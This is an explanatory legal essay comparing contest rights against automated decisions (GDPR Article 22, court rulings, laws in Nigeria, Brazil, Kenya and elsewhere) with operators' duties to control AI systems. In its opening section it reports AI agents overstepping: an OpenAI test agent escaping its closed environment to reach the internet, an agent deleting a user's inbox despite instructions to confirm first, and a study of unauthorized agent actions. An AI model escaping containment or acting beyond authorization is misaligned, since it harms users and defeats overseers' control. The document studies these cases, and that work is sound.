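# Two conceptions of human oversight in AI law: a person's right to contest decisions and an operator's duty to control systems

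## What are the two conceptions of human oversight in AI law?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Legislators have put the idea into law in two forms, which share the name "human oversight" but deal with quite different situations. Some laws give a person affected by an automated decision the right to demand an explanation or ask for a human to review the case. Under other laws, the business that builds or runs the system has a duty to watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

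A German case shows the situation behind the right. A customer with a high income and a good credit history applied to Deutsche Kreditbank for a credit card, and the bank's software rejected the application. The customer asked for the reasons and complained to Berlin's data protection authority. In May 2023 the authority fined the bank €300,000 for not properly fulfilling the customer's rights, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under EU data protection law. An applicant whose loan is refused by a bank's software is in the same position. The software has already made its decision, and the applicant wants a person to account for that decision and perhaps change it, which doesn't require the bank to switch the software off.

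The operator's duty to control a system applies to a different kind of case, in which an AI agent is still at work. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses "agent" to mean a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement and has direct access to tools such as browsers, files and code. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on an information-search task in a closed environment that should have had no internet access. The agent found a gap and sent queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026),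 in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Since there was no decision to appeal, the outcome depended on whether somebody noticed the problem, had the means to stop the run, and used them.

Agents also overstep in more ordinary settings. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that she lost hundreds of emails and, because she could not stop the agent remotely, had to go to her computer and switch it off.

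Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents act outside a user's instruction. They wrote 286 tasks, each with a list of unauthorized actions, and ran four models on them in several configurations. The agents took at least one of those actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. This figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible. More important for the law, agents in matched pairs of tasks overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so many oversteps leave nobody with an obvious reason to complain.

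### A right to contest and a duty to control

A *contest right* is an affected person's legal right to challenge an automated decision, usually through an explanation, a hearing or a human review. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, which provides for human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Contest rights usually apply to a *solely automated decision*, which a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. *The right to human decision*, a study of proposals for such rights, distinguishes the right to contest from two stronger ones: a right to opt out of automated decision-making in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether.

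An *operator control duty* is a legal duty on the developer or user of an AI system to monitor it, intervene in it or stop it, whether or not anyone complains. The standard example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes the article as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override and stop it.

| | Contest right | Operator control duty |
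|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | The affected person, who may choose not to use it | The developer or deployer, who must use it |
| What triggers it | A decision about the person, followed by the person's request | The running of the system; for a stop, a sign of danger or malfunction |
| What it is exercised on | One decision | A running system and everything it produces |
| When it applies | After the decision | During operation |
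| What the remedy is | Reasons, a hearing, a new decision | Correction, override, suspension or shutdown |

The two conceptions differ more in the power they grant than the table suggests. A bank can normally switch off its own software whenever it likes, so a duty to control that software gives the bank no new power and only removes the option of doing nothing. The applicant has no power over the bank until the law grants some. This difference affects enforcement. If an applicant doesn't contest a refusal, nobody has broken the law by failing to review it. An operator that stops watching its system may break the law immediately, but an outsider has to discover the breach.

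Both forms of oversight also depend on what the person exercising them knows. A person can contest a decision only after learning that software made it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that a breach is practically impossible to detect when the business does not disclose its use of automation. Once the person knows, dissatisfaction is enough to start a challenge. The overseer of a running system must make a harder judgment about whether the evidence justifies interrupting it. Perez treats this as a separate legal question from who may order the stop, and also asks whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the danger. Merely requiring a stop button by statute does not settle any of these questions.

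The two conceptions also differ in whether they address one decision or a whole system. A successful challenge may get one applicant a loan, but it doesn't change the software, so the next applicant with the same record may well be refused too. Shutting the software down prevents further refusals but does nothing for people already turned away. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also counts changes to the model, full retraining and changes to the data that feed it as forms of intervention.

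### Who is involved, and with what kind of AI

Four parties recur in these laws. The *affected person* is the person a system makes a decision about, called the "data subject" in data protection law. The *developer*, which the AI Act calls the "provider", builds the system or has it built, and puts it on the market. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. *Operator* here means either a developer or a deployer. The GDPR places its duties on a "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. In a lending case, the controller is normally the deployer. The *regulator* is the public authority that investigates and fines.

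In the credit card case, the customer was the affected person, the bank was the deployer and the Berlin authority was the regulator. These roles are harder to assign in the September incident, because OpenAI was both the developer and the only user, and the agent had made no decision about any member of the public. Yue both set the agent to work and suffered the consequences.

The kind of AI also matters. A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of task, unlike a bank's scoring program, which does one. Other companies can build it into many products, so the same model might draft letters in one office and sort job applications in another. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models. US state laws define this category by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *High-risk* AI, called "high-impact" in South Korea, is AI used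 in fields that a statute lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as hiring, credit or medical devices.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Statutes word the idea differently, but both conditions matter. A scoring program that turns away good customers for years is a bad program but still under full control, because the bank chose it and could withdraw it at any time. The September agent arguably met both conditions for two and a half hours, though the meaning of "readily" is open to dispute. That incident also shows why it helps to distinguish *shutdown capability*, the technical ability to stop a model running, from a legal duty to use it. OpenAI's staff could end the run by hand, and eventually did, but a duty would concern how soon they had to do so.

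### Three jobs for a human

People use "oversight" for at least three different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

In one conception, a person takes part in each decision. A loan officer who must sign every refusal before it goes out is said to be "in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without them. Agents can also work this way, by asking before they act. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and the agents that asked may already have been more cautious.

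Another job is supervising a running system, or being "on the loop". The system produces decisions by default, and the human can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation, on which the computer at level 5 acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, only the level 6 system will go on acting.

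Baum and Laux go further and argue that only the supervisor is an overseer. On their view, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every decision is a component of the process and does not oversee it. Not everyone uses the word so strictly, but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, comes close. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as requiring a human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The last condition excludes some people who are monitoring a system. *AI agents behaving badly real world cautionary tales*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a company founder, Jeremy Crane, who could do nothing when a coding agent he was monitoring deleted data.

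The remaining job, reviewing afterwards, takes two forms. A deployer may go through a week's logs and adjust the system, which changes only future decisions. A reviewer under a contest right reopens one past decision without changing the system. Baum and Laux count the log-reader as a supervisor who acts with a delay. The reviewer of a single finished case fits awkwardly into their scheme, which they confine to the human's role while a system is in operation. Their test for telling supervision from later review is still useful, because it depends on whether the human can act before the decision takes effect, not on how much time has passed. Under this test, a bank that holds its refusals overnight for a human check is supervising, while one that sends them out at once and waits for complaints is reviewing.

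The difference may be tolerable for a loan, since a bank can often reverse a refusal a week later, but nobody can unsend an email to a third party. For this reason, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review after the fact is not enough for agents whose irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Live supervision is not always possible either. In an example from Baum and Laux, no one can correct a car's emergency braking in the moment, but a human can set the braking thresholds beforehand and revise them later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar role for a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

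The right to contest decisions mostly calls for a reviewer, while the duty to control systems mostly calls for a supervisor. The person in the loop matters to both because a decision doesn't count as solely automated if that person is meaningfully involved.

### Whether the two are rivals

A single statute can contain both conceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR is framed as an individual right, but Levitina reads it as a general prohibition on solely automated decisions, with exceptions, which would bind a business before anyone objects. The GDPR also requires controllers to assess the risks of automated decision-making in advance. The AI Act mostly imposes duties on operators but includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions. South Korea's AI statute also combines the two approaches.

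The claim that the two conceptions are rivals should therefore be tested rather than assumed. Some evidence does suggest friction between them. Levitina describes how a business that adds a human to its process can treat its decisions as no longer solely automated, and on a narrow reading of the GDPR it then need not tell people that software was involved. In that case, a step that looks like more oversight deprives the affected person of the chance to contest the decision.

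Other evidence suggests that the two address separate problems. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the gap for informational and economic harms, such as fraud or biased risk scoring, was mostly legal, because someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority to. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly technical. Two language models did the coding, so the proportions are best treated as rough, and Perez studied the power to stop a system, not the power to have a decision reviewed. Still, if the pattern holds, each would be a poor substitute for the other, since a better off switch would do little for a refused borrower, and a right to review would do little for someone watching an agent that has no working switch. The two would compete only in a weaker sense,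 if legislators treated enacting one as a reason to omit the other.

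## How does a right to human review of an automated decision work?

In the EU, a borrower whose application a bank's software has refused can ask for a human to review the case under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article prohibits most solely automated decisions with serious effects but permits some on certain conditions, including human review. Much of the litigation has therefore concerned whether a decision falls under the article.

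### From a French ban to a European right

The idea goes back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as the basis for a ruling that assessed that person's conduct. Public bodies and private businesses could use such a profile, but not as the *seul fondement* (sole basis) of their decision. These limits applied whether or not anyone objected. Article 3 gave individuals a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

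The EU adopted the idea in 1995, in Article 15 of Directive 95/46, and reworded the ban as a right. Member states had to give every person the right "not to be subject to a decision" that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Businesses could still make such decisions in connection with a contract if the person got what they had asked for. Otherwise they needed suitable safeguards, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view", though the directive did not mention a human reviewer.

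The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22(1) keeps the older form, a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", and paragraph 3 mentions human intervention for the first time. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU read the Article 22(1) right as a prohibition, which binds a business before anyone objects. That reading brings European law back close to France's original rule.

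### A refused loan, test by test

Suppose a bank's website rejects a loan application within seconds. Article 22 helps the applicant only if the case passes several tests.

The right applies only if the bank used personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person, such as an applicant's income and payment history. A limited company that applied for the same loan would normally not have this right, even if the refusal was fully automated.

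There must also be a decision. The refusal counts as one, since recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. The test is harder to apply when the bank buys a score from another company. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that Article 22 covers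 the granting and refusal of credit, but it was much less clear whether a score was itself a decision.

The Court held that a credit score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which generally lacks the relevant information, rather than on the agency that has it. But the ruling puts agencies in an odd position, because whether a score is a decision now depends on what the lender does with it. The same score could be a decision if one bank follows it mechanically and ordinary data if another doesn't.

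Article 22 applies only if the decision is solely automated. In the example, the refusal arrived within seconds, so a person is unlikely to have taken part. If a loan officer had read the file and been free to approve the loan against the software's recommendation, Article 22 would not apply. A decision falls somewhere between these cases if an officer clicks "confirm" on whatever the screen shows.

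The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". Credit cases tend to rely on the second phrase, because nobody has a general right to borrow and so refusing a loan doesn't usually change anyone's legal position. In SCHUFA the Court readily found that a score of this kind affects people at least significantly. Showing a credit card advertisement to one website visitor and not another would not normally have such an effect.

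The last test is whether one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. They cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If none applies, the bank broke the law by letting the software decide, and offering a review afterwards doesn't make the decision lawful. If one does, the bank may let the software decide but must provide safeguards. The right to human review therefore applies mainly to automated decisions that are otherwise lawful.

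A bank would probably rely on the contract exception, but it is debatable whether automatic refusal is "necessary" for lending when a loan officer could do the same job more slowly. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, automation isn't necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist, although a very large volume of applications can justify it. Consent is a weaker basis, because a borrower who must tick a box to be considered may not have consented freely. Authorization by national law can also fail. In SCHUFA, the German court had serious doubts that Germany's statute on credit scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to decide. If the statute was incompatible, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive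 data such as health records.

### What the applicant can demand

When the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22(3) guarantees the applicant three things as a minimum. The applicant can have a person step in "on the part of the controller", can give their own side of the case, and can challenge the outcome. When a national statute authorizes the decision instead, the Court of Justice of the EU requires that statute to provide at least the same three rights.

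The reviewer can thus be an employee of the bank that refused the loan. Article 22 does not require an independent reviewer or a different result. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the bank must tell the applicant within a month what it has done about the request, and can extend the deadline by two months in complex cases. An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for damage.

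Contesting a decision is difficult without knowing the reasons for it. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU considered what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, and it explained only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

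A Viennese court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information she was given.

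The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their own case. The business must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The business must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. The bank in the loan example might say that the software would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €300 more a month.

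Such an explanation is useful to someone who wants to reapply or correct a wrong income figure, but less so to someone who thinks the bank should not consider a particular factor at all, such as the applicant's address. It also has to be true, which CK had good reason to doubt. The Court dealt with this partly through its rule on trade secrets. A business that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion.

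### The token reviewer

A business can try to avoid these rules by adding a human to the process, as Levitina describes. If that human merely confirms the software's recommendation, but the business successfully argues that the decision wasn't solely automated, the applicant loses the safeguards and perhaps the explanation too. Article 15 guarantees an explanation "at least" for decisions under Article 22, and Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, notes that academics still debate whether the guarantee extends further.

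Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the argument in the Amsterdam District Court, which decided three of their cases in March 2021. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation. One of the Uber cases concerned drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team then investigated, and that a deactivation needed the unanimous agreement of two team members. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement and ruled against the drivers on that point.

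The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the same process more closely in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports different outcomes for four drivers. The court found that three of the deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the human members of the team influenced the decision, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

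The court did not think the reviews of the other three were "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint, a trade publication, adds that staff made the decisions remotely from an office in Krakow and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications those staff had. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Ola appeal ruling, also records the requirement that human control be meaningful and not a token act. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered €584,000 in penalty payments, according to the record of the Uber case kept by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

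In these rulings, the courts looked at what the reviewer did in the individual case, regardless of the business's written procedures. The 2018 guidelines similarly call for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In practice, the business has to produce the evidence because only the business has it. The two courts probably disagreed about the same process because the District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal asked what the procedure had contributed in each driver's case.

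The interview is a less convincing indicator than it looks, because it shows that somebody spoke to the driver but not that the conversation could have changed the outcome. A company that learned from the ruling only that it should interview drivers could add a short phone call to every deactivation and change nothing else. Even a reviewer with the authority to change the outcome may tend to agree with the software, a tendency that researchers have studied in experiments.

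In SCHUFA, the Court dealt with one version of the problem differently. If the agency's score is already the decision, a bank employee who later signs the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. However, the Court tied this reasoning to situations with three parties, so it is less clear whether it helps a customer whose bank calculates the score itself and has a clerk confirm it.

Regulators have also acted where they found no human reviewer at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of European drivers. The French authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines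 Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, says that the suspensions were usually brief, and plans to appeal. It also points out that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. If no exception under Article 22(2) applied, a chance to dispute the decision afterwards would not make it lawful.

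### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a narrower right that is harder for deployers to avoid by adding a token reviewer. Article 86 applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a loan applicant can ask what part the software played even if a loan officer conscientiously made the final choice. High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions to end a working relationship, so the article could cover both the refused borrower and the deactivated driver.

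Article 86 entitles the person to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't include a right to human review, to state a view or to contest the outcome. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone with a claim under Article 22 would normally use the GDPR. If a human was involved in the decision, the person could get reasons under the AI Act but would need another law, such as discrimination or consumer law, to challenge it.

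Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system was involved. A separate reform, the Digital Omnibus on AI, addressed when this duty starts to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the reform on 7 May 2026 that would set fixed dates.

### The proposed change to Article 22

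A different part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package for simplifying EU digital rules, would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. It would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which businesses may make them. It would also allow a business to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The refused borrower could then no longer challenge the decision on the ground that a loan officer could have made it, but would keep the safeguards in Article 22(3).

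Business groups have welcomed this as a clarification. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argued that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards, and a separate EDRi position paper (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. This reframing may have less practical effect than the objection suggests, because the permitted grounds would stay the same and a decision outside them would still be unlawful. The change to the necessity test seems more serious, since contracts cover most of what banks, insurers and platforms do.

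Member states appear to have resisted the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, had dropped those changes. The governments may have revised that part by the time they settled their formal position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the Parliament had agreed its own position. The Omnibus has therefore not yet changed Article 22, and the wording that the Court interpreted in SCHUFA still applies.

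### How often people use the right

There seem to be no published figures on how often people ask for a human review under Article 22, or how often a review changes the result. People send requests to individual businesses, and the GDPR doesn't require businesses to publish a count. The available numbers come from particular disputes. More than 170 drivers supported the French complaint against Uber. The company says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and cites this figure to argue that the fine is disproportionate. Neither number shows how many drivers asked for a review.

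The reported cases show how long a disputed claim can take. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, but the case then had to return to the court in Wiesbaden. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. The Uber drivers complained in 2020, six years before the fine. Few people would pursue a refused loan or a €10 phone contract for that long on their own. The drivers had help from a French human rights association and from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that, according to Sterling, is now preparing a class action for compensation.

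## How did the right spread beyond Europe, and what changed on the way?

Nigeria and Brazil both based their rules on European ones, but the two rules differ. In Nigeria, a borrower whose loan application is refused by a bank's software can ask for a person to step in. In Brazil, the borrower can ask for a review, but the bank may let a second program carry it out. According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right, including those of China, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay. Many did so in ethics guidelines, though, and the binding statutes differ on whether a human has to be involved.

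### How the right travelled

The best evidence of copying is the wording of the statutes. Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* repeats Article 22 of the GDPR almost clause by clause, including a right to human intervention "on the part of the data controller". Argentina's data protection law of 2000 forbids judicial and administrative decisions that have an automated profile as their *único fundamento* ("sole basis"), the Spanish equivalent of *seul fondement* in the French law of 1978.

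South Africa based its rule on the 1995 directive. Like the directive's rule, section 71 of the Government of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), known as POPIA, covers profiles of a person's performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. It also allows an automated decision in connection with a contract if the person got what they asked for, and otherwise requires that they have a chance to state their case. Neither section 71 nor the directive mentions a human reviewer.

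Kenya's *Data Protection Act* seems to draw on two models. Section 35 begins by following the GDPR, but the procedure it then sets out closely matches section 14 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. The business must notify the person in writing, and the person may ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that isn't solely automated. The UK act gave people one month from the notice to ask, whereas Kenya's lets them ask "after a reasonable period". Read literally, this means they have to wait before asking, which is probably a drafting slip.

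*Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, a page from Kenya's Ministry of Sports and Heritage, describes the bill as following the EU's path. It also links the timing to public concern about the data that the government was collecting for a registration scheme called Huduma Namba. *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, similarly lists a planned national digital identity programme among the reasons for Nigeria's act. Both governments needed a data protection law for their own purposes, and the right to contest decisions may simply have come with the European template.

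The EU also gives other countries an incentive to imitate it. Under the GDPR, businesses in another country can receive personal data from Europe without special contracts if the European Commission has found that country's protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Lawyers call this finding an adequacy decision. The Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (2017), in which the EU's data protection authorities set out the criteria, covers automated decisions. The other country should allow significant, solely automated decisions only under set conditions. People should be able to learn the reasons, correct wrong data and contest a decision that rests on "an incorrect factual basis". The criteria do not require a human reviewer.

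The Commission has applied even these criteria lightly. Japan received its adequacy decision in January 2019 without any general rule on automated decisions, and South Korea received one in 2021, before its Personal Information Protection Act included a right concerning them. Brazil's followed in January 2026. The European Commission (2026) found that Brazil governs automated decisions "in a way similar to Article 22", although Brazil had deliberately removed human review from its law. It added that the issue rarely arises, because a business that collects data in the EU and uses it to make decisions will typically be subject to the GDPR anyway. The prospect of an adequacy decision may well persuade a country to pass a data protection law, but it does much less to explain why the law includes this right, and it gives legislators no reason to require human review.

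The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, offers a treaty instead. Its Convention 108 on data protection dates from 1981 and is open to countries outside Europe. The original had no right concerning automated decisions, but a 2018 protocol adds one. The amended treaty is usually called Convention 108+. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration", and a right to learn the reasoning behind results that affect them. States may authorize such decisions by law if they provide safeguards. The treaty's wording does not specify who or what must consider the person's views.

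Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. In December 2023, the international lawyer Shany counted 31 in *From digital rights to international human rights*, three of them from outside Europe. The treaty can't explain much of the right's spread so far. Uruguay, one of the three, gave people a right to challenge automated assessments in 2008, a decade before Convention 108+ existed. None of the six jurisdictions in the table below had joined even the original Convention 108 when it passed its law.

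Regional texts in Africa seem to have had equally little influence on these countries. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection contains a version of the right and entered into force in June 2023, but South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were not among the 15 states that had ratified it by then. Nigeria belongs to the Economic Community of West African States, which adopted a data protection act with limits on computerized decisions in 2010, but Nigeria's 2023 law used the GDPR's wording instead. Regional texts may have mattered more to smaller states with fewer legal drafters.

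The evidence for outside influence on Quebec's rule is second-hand. Mondaq's *Automated decision making*, a commentary for businesses on the province's reform bill, describes the bill as following regulators in Europe and South America. Quebec and China each worded the right in their own way. Article 24 of the Chinese law also includes a ban on unreasonable differences in the prices that software offers to different customers, a subject that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't address.

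### Six statutes compared

The Chinese rule in the table comes from the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), or PIPL. Brazil's is in its general data protection law, the LGPD. Quebec's is a 2021 addition to the Government of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993).

| Provision | Trigger | Must a human review? | Explanation | Exceptions |
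|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, PIPL Article 24 | An automated decision that may significantly affect a person's rights and interests | Not expressly, but the person can refuse a solely automated decision | "Clarification" on request | None in the article |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests, including credit profiling | No | Criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets | None in the article |
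| Quebec, section 12.1 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | A staff member able to review must be available to receive comments | Notice in every case; data used, reasons and main factors on request | None in the section |
| South Africa, POPIA section 71 | A solely automated decision based on a profile, with legal consequences or a substantial effect | No, but the person can make representations in some contract cases | Enough about the underlying logic to make those representations | Contract; a law or code of conduct with safeguards |
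| Kenya, section 35 | A solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | Yes, if the person asks for a decision that isn't solely automated | Written notice; regulations add information about the logic | Contract, law or consent, but notice and reconsideration still apply |
| Nigeria, section 37 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request | Existence, significance and expected consequences | Contract, written law or consent, but the safeguards still apply |

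Quebec's trigger is the widest, because the decision doesn't have to be important. A retailer whose software uses personal information to refuse a customer a small discount would have to give the same notice as a bank refusing a mortgage. South Africa's trigger is narrow because it requires a profile, but section 71 protects "him, her or it", and the act, unlike the GDPR, covers companies as well as people.

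Quebec and Kenya also address the problem of undisclosed automation that Levitina identified in Europe, by requiring businesses to tell people about the automation without waiting for a request. A Quebec business must do so by the time it announces the decision. It must also keep the information it used for at least a year afterwards, which gives the borrower some time to find out what went wrong.

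The explanations these laws require vary more than the copied wording suggests. Nigeria's right of access covers the existence, significance and expected consequences of automated decision-making, but omits the GDPR's phrase about the logic involved, on which the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling rests. A Nigerian court could still infer a right to reasons from the right to contest, but it would have less text to support that reading. Quebec's wording is stronger because it entitles people to the reasons and the "principal factors and parameters that led to the decision".

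In South Africa, *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* points out that the act grants no explicit right to an explanation. Section 71 requires information about the logic of a decision only to help the person make representations, and only under the contract exception. This may not matter much to a refused borrower, because a bank relying on that exception must provide the information and a chance to make representations when it hasn't met the applicant's request. If a code of conduct governs the decision instead, the borrower has to rely on the code.

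Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* add detail to its Data Protection Act. They require meaningful information about the logic involved, appropriate statistical methods, steps against discrimination, and a way for the person to obtain human intervention. But they define an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", so even a token human review could exempt a decision from these requirements. The act's own list of data subjects' rights also omits protection from automated decisions. *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019*, a Kenyan legal commentary from Vellum, describes a draft amendment that would add it.

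### How Brazil removed the human

Brazil's law originally let people request a review *por pessoa natural*, meaning by a human being. That wording appears in Article 20 as Congress passed it in 2018, one of three versions preserved in the Government of Brazil's compiled text. In December 2018, before the law took effect, a provisional measure (a presidential decree with the force of law) deleted those words. The 2019 law confirming the measure kept the deletion. Congress tried to restore a form of human review in a separate paragraph, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it.

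The president justified the veto on commercial grounds, telling Congress that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. The president also warned that it would damage credit risk analysis and, as a result, affect the supply and price of consumer credit. Brazil thus dropped the requirement largely because of its effect on credit decisions, which Europeans use as the standard example of why people need human review. The argument has some force if every refusal triggers a review, since a lender that automates small loans may not be able to afford to have a loan officer review each one. But the right applied only on request, and nobody had figures on how many borrowers would ask.

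On 2 October 2019 Congress let the veto stand. Overturning it would have taken the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), published by Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company. Serpro concluded that another machine may now carry out the review.

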